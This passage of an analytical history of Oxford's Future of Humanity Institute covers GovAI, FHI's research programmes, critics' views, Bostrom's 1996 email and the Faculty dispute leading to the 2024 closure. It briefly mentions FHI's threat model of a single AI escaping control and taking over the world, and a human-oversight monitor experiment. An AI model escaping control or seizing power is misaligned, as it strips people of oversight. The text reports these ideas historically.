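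The plan was for Dafoe to co-lead the nonprofit while working at DeepMind. One reader of the announcement objected that this would be a severe conflict of interest, because AI regulation could affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. A member of GovAI replied that staff would stay out of decisions in which they had a clear conflict. When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel led it as Acting Director, and Dafoe was President, with an advisory role. GovAI had left the University but kept its offices in the same building as FHI.

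Garfinkel, who had been with the group since Yale, still leads it as Executive Director. According to GovAI, in 2025 its research team grew from 11 people to 17, and a record 74 people took its three-month fellowship. It now has offices in London and Washington, and advises governments and AI companies on subjects such as biological risk and the effects of AI on jobs.

Dafoe is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind. GovAI lists him as an affiliate. Ding and FHI's former manager Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are on GovAI's board, but Dafoe is not. Leung is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI.

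### The Research Scholars Programme and the smaller groups

FHI never lacked applicants, but Sandberg recalls that many seemed too attached to a narrow topic and uninterested in connecting it with anyone else's. FHI responded with the Research Scholars Programme, whose two-year posts gave young researchers time to learn, try out ideas and contribute to other people's work. Owen Cotton-Barratt led it until he resigned in 2021. Ough writes that colleagues admired his ability to spot promising people and steer them towards productive research. In 2018, FHI also began to fund doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

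The biosecurity team, whose members included Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, studied natural and engineered diseases. Early in 2020 it warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. During the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and gave several governments custom analyses. Jan Brauner and colleagues used data from 41 countries to estimate which government measures did the most to slow the first wave of COVID-19. Sandberg calls their article, published in *Science* in 2021, one of the ten most widely referenced in the journal's history. This is hard to believe if he means academic citations, but the article was certainly widely read.

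Owain Evans, like Armstrong, worked on technical AI safety. In a 2017 project, he and his colleagues had a person watch a learning system and block any disastrous action before it happened. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the watching. Evans later worked with two research scholars on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models answer questions truthfully or repeat popular mistakes. Ough says major developers still use it.

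Ough also credits two other researchers who spent time at FHI, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers use their preferences to train it. Leike and Christiano did that work after their time at FHI, so the institute can claim only part of the credit for their development as researchers.

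In FHI's final years, Robert Long led a programme on digital minds, which studied whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they were. In 2023, Long, Patrick Butlin and many colleagues published a method for investigating whether AI systems are conscious. They worked out what features each leading scientific theory of consciousness would require, then looked for those features in the design of existing AI systems. Asking a chatbot about its feelings would tell them little, because it has learned from people's descriptions of their own feelings.

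### Disagreements about the quality of the research

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI who became a critic of it, accepts that its work may have been influential. But she told Ough that "a good part of it was of low quality", and perhaps harmful to the understanding of global risk. She mainly objects to dividing existential risk into separate subjects such as AI, disease and climate change. She would rather study the institutions and incentives that make many dangers worse at once.

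Ough uses factory farming as an example. Its profits go to a few companies while everyone shares the risk that it will start a pandemic. A researcher who thinks of pandemics as a biological problem may work on better masks and never ask why outbreaks have become more frequent. FHI usually replied that such questions were legitimate but unlikely to give a small institute quick results.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has a higher opinion of FHI. He told Ough that Bostrom and his colleagues had "backed up their public prominence with significant research", unlike famous writers such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Pinker, who had commented on humanity's future without studying it in the same depth. Baum does think FHI's best-known picture of AI, a single system that escapes and takes over the world, is now dated, since developers seem to be producing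 many systems. But he was reluctant to call it a mistake, because Bostrom was writing before there was much AI to observe, and the technology could still change direction.

Baum sets a fairly low standard when he compares full-time researchers with celebrities. Cremer's criticism goes deeper, but in the remarks Ough reports, she does not say which papers were poor. Her objection to separate categories applies to *The Precipice*, where Ord gives each danger its own probability, but is less convincing against Dafoe's group, which studied the competition between companies and governments that could make AI dangerous.

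## The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy and the closure

FHI's staff had complained about the Faculty for years, but several of them told Ough that relations worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson became its chair. Timpson declined to comment, so this account comes only from FHI's side. In the same year FHI won its largest grant and launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave the Faculty many more appointments to process and would have strained relations under any chair.

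The Faculty had its own complaints. Staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These were small matters, but they helped give FHI a reputation for being difficult.

FHI found the Faculty slow and inflexible. One former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that the institute had lost a new hire because of a delay. Bostrom thought the Faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and then replacing them with a similar person 40 years later, whereas FHI wanted to be able to change direction.

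In 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute and voted on them. Many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some mentioned a hiring freeze. Someone also warned that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents that nobody else read. This warning got 10 votes, compared with 15 for the most popular suggestion. The staff member who described the list to Ough said that it, too, seemed to have stayed in a private document that nobody else read.

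Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when, he says, new rules and procedures were slowing FHI down. FHI was then near its largest size and still had much of its biggest grant, so that would have been a better time to leave than 2023. But the University held the grant money, and Bostrom would have needed help from Oxford or Open Philanthropy to take it elsewhere.

### The freeze

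In late 2020 FHI was stopped from hiring staff, taking on research scholars and raising money. Sandberg says the Faculty imposed the freeze, while Ough attributes it to the University. FHI had to negotiate occasional exceptions. All the former staff Ough interviewed believed that Oxford meant to stifle their work. Oxford did not give him its reasons.

The ban on fundraising shocked Richard Chappell, the philosopher who had objected to FHI's short contracts. In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, he called it extremely unusual and wondered whether Oxford had hurt its own finances for the sake of academic politics. An anonymous commenter replied that FHI had at least £10m in the bank in 2020 and could survive without new donations. The commenter thought it more useful to ask what problems at FHI had led the Faculty to act, and why nobody had solved them in the next two or three years.

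The £10m figure looks high, because Open Philanthropy had firmly committed at most about that much in 2018 and FHI had been spending money for two years. But the commenter was probably right that FHI could manage without new donations for a while. The hiring ban did more damage, because FHI could not make much use of its money without new staff.

Sandberg says much of the £13.3m grant remained unspent because the Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed the freeze. FHI was therefore having trouble spending the money even before late 2020. Sandberg does not say how much was left or what happened to it.

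FHI's short contracts made the hiring freeze worse. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg says that the high turnover "really bit us once we could not hire". A three-year contract signed just before the freeze would have ended in late 2023. The Faculty could shrink the institute without dismissing anyone, by refusing to replace people who left.

### The forecasting project and the appeal to the vice-chancellor

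Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led its COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave of the pandemic. He wanted to expand it to give medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, but the expansion never happened. According to Ough, the project had an offer of philanthropic funding, but the University would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to use it to hire outside software engineers.

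Since Kulveit hoped to warn of the second wave, his plan probably failed before the freeze began. If so, the University's ordinary procedures, rather than the freeze, prevented FHI from hiring programmers during the pandemic. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and that he came to worry about the same problem with other risks FHI studied. FHI's staff thought people had died because of the delay. This is hard to establish, because forecasts save lives only if governments act on them.

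FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor, who runs the University, to give FHI more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Universities have good reason to resist donors who tell them how to run a department, and the Faculty was unlikely to welcome the appeal either.

In 2021 GovAI left Oxford and Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from FHI. His critical letter to Bostrom later reached the Faculty. Sandberg writes that FHI lost lead researchers because of the freeze and, above all, a promising and diverse group of junior ones. In 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its website. Its seminars became less frequent, and senior staff came to the office less often. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death".

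For a few months in 2022, FHI's staff hoped for funding from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who was planning large donations to longtermist causes (projects to protect and improve the far future). People from FHI travelled to the Bahamas, where he was based, though Ough reports that Toby Ord was reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed later that year, and Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of FHI. FHI might not have been able to accept his money anyway, because of the ban on fundraising.

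### Bostrom's 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written at 23 to the Extropians, an online group interested in using technology to extend human lives and abilities. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote, as an example of blunt speech, that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people or think it right to treat them badly. He then used a racial slur to describe how he thought most people would understand the sentence.

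Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, had found the email. Bostrom expected it to come out and published it himself with an apology. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the email disgusting, repudiated it and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that it is deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability. He said he was not an expert on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and left that question to others. He rejected eugenics in the usual sense of the word but supported wide parental choice over genetic screening.

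Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and a former colleague told Ough it was "insensitive". Torres and other critics took the email and apology as evidence that eugenics was a motive behind longtermism. Bostrom had rejected the slur more clearly than the email's claim about intelligence. He wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views, then or now, but did not say whether he still believed that claim.

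The Faculty Board was more direct, saying on 13 January that it rejected both the views and the language in the email, according to *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell. The University also condemned Bostrom's views and said it was investigating. One Black student told Cherwell she was terrified that someone who could have taught her would suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt the Faculty was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. FHI's staff thought the Faculty was hostile to them, but the Faculty was also under pressure to be tougher on Bostrom.

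Bostrom sent the email nine years before FHI was founded, but he wrote the apology as its director, when the institute badly needed the Faculty's goodwill. A shorter apology that withdrew the claim and did not discuss eugenics would probably have done less damage. Sandberg admits that FHI several times made "serious missteps" because it misjudged how other parts of the University would take its messages. He gives no examples, so he may not have had the apology in mind.

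### A suspended director

The University suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. A former colleague described him as "an extreme stickler for rules", which suggests that he obeyed the ban on contact. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough heard that the University refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. They therefore had nobody who could negotiate for them.

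The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour on 10 August 2023. The University told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom added these words below the apology, in an extract that leaves out part of the text, and Ough also reported them. The passages Bostrom quotes are about his beliefs and sincerity, not how he ran FHI. He returned to work, but the freeze continued.

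### Attempts to save the institute

In its last years, FHI's senior staff considered four ways to rescue the institute. One was the plan to appoint a chief executive to work alongside Bostrom. Ough does not say why they did not carry it out. A new appointment would probably have needed the Faculty's permission under the freeze, and a better manager would still have had to persuade the Faculty to lift the freeze.

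They also thought about joining one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing. This would have kept FHI in Oxford but outside the Faculty. Ough does not explain why this plan failed either.

FHI could have left the University, as GovAI had done, but its staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Their reluctance was reasonable, because the institute had always relied on the University's name to make unusual research respectable, though by 2023 staying offered them very little.

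FHI got as far as discussing a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. Its staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the plan, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

### The closure and Oxford's explanation

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Hammond heard about the closure in March 2024, when a University IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. He told Ough that he was not even surprised to hear it that way. Bostrom, who was working on a book in the Alps, said the end came as a relief because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out".

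Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Ord organised a pub gathering that the staff called FHI's wake, and gave a eulogy. He said that the institute's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to end it. He then posted the closing notice, in which the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty.

The University's public statements were brief and polite. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their important contribution. The headline quotes Torres's description of the ideas behind FHI. The University told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had closed FHI after doing so. It expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the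 work. Ord did so for a time at the Oxford Martin School.

Neither statement explains the freeze, although universities do reorganise their research and Oxford may have had good reasons not to discuss its staff in public. Bostrom says the University told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He says he asked whether his email had played any part and was told it had not. Ough, who reported this conversation, adds that Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom's account.

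### Which explanations fit the dates

The freeze began about two years before either the email or the FTX scandal, so neither can have caused it. They may have made it harder for FHI to get the freeze lifted. They could also have influenced the decision on contracts in late 2023, despite the denial Bostrom reports.

Carrick Flynn, who had dealt with the Faculty on FHI's behalf, blames the University. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" after a struggle lasting years. Bostrom called the situation with the Faculty "intolerable" but spoke gently about the people who worked there. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have much regard for FHI. Their hostility could explain why the Faculty acted so severely, but it fits less well with the early 2010s, when Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings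 won the help of the Faculty's head of administration.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks "garden variety incompetence" in how Bostrom handled the Faculty was probably the biggest cause of the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI about five years before the freeze, so he is judging its later years partly from what he saw earlier. However, he saw that relations were already bad in 2011, long before Timpson became chair, which is good evidence against putting all the blame on the Faculty's later leaders. But FHI survived for another nine years before the freeze, so something else must have changed.

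FHI's growth is the most likely reason relations worsened after 2018. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg, who accepts that FHI neglected university politics, compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole. A small institute could neglect the Faculty without causing much trouble, but the same habits caused much more work once FHI had around 40 staff and wanted to hire more. This explanation does not require anyone to have acted out of spite.

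Niel Bowerman pointed out that the Faculty prized journal papers more than FHI did. This difference was there from the start, but it mattered more as new funders gave FHI greater freedom. It helps explain why few philosophers seem to have defended the institute, though it does not explain why the Faculty acted in 2020.

Readers of Sandberg's report disagreed about how much Oxford had gained from FHI. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, listed more than a dozen ideas for which he thought FHI deserved significant credit. Another reader replied that an ordinary philosophy faculty would see a short list of papers for nearly two decades' work. Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige but would, over time, add more to it than it had taken. If he is right, the Faculty had to deal with the paperwork long before it could see most of the benefit.

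The reason Oxford reportedly gave Bostrom also has some support from FHI's side, because Sandberg says the Faculty had limited capacity for hiring. But FHI had money that might have paid for more administrators if the Faculty had allowed it to hire them, and a transfer to Physics would have relieved the Faculty of the work. If the Faculty did block that transfer, it must have had another motive too.

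The dates are most consistent with rapid growth having put too much strain on a relationship that FHI had neglected for years. The freeze and short contracts that followed would probably have closed the institute even without the email. It is harder to judge whether the freeze was a fair response, because the Faculty has not given its side.

### Oxford after FHI

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about how AI could help people flourish. Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more attention to classical philosophy. He offers no direct evidence of this, but the Faculty was evidently still willing to host broad research on the future of AI. It also had room for another institute, although a new lab may have needed much less administration than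 FHI.

The Global Priorities Institute is a more useful comparison, because it belonged to the Faculty at the same time as FHI. It also studied large questions about how to do good and employed William MacAskill, who helped Ord found effective altruism. It was still open when FHI closed, and Ough cited it as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. He described it as "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand, which supports Bowerman's explanation. But Ough did not compare how the directors dealt with the Faculty or how much hiring they asked it to do, so better management or slower growth could also account for the difference.
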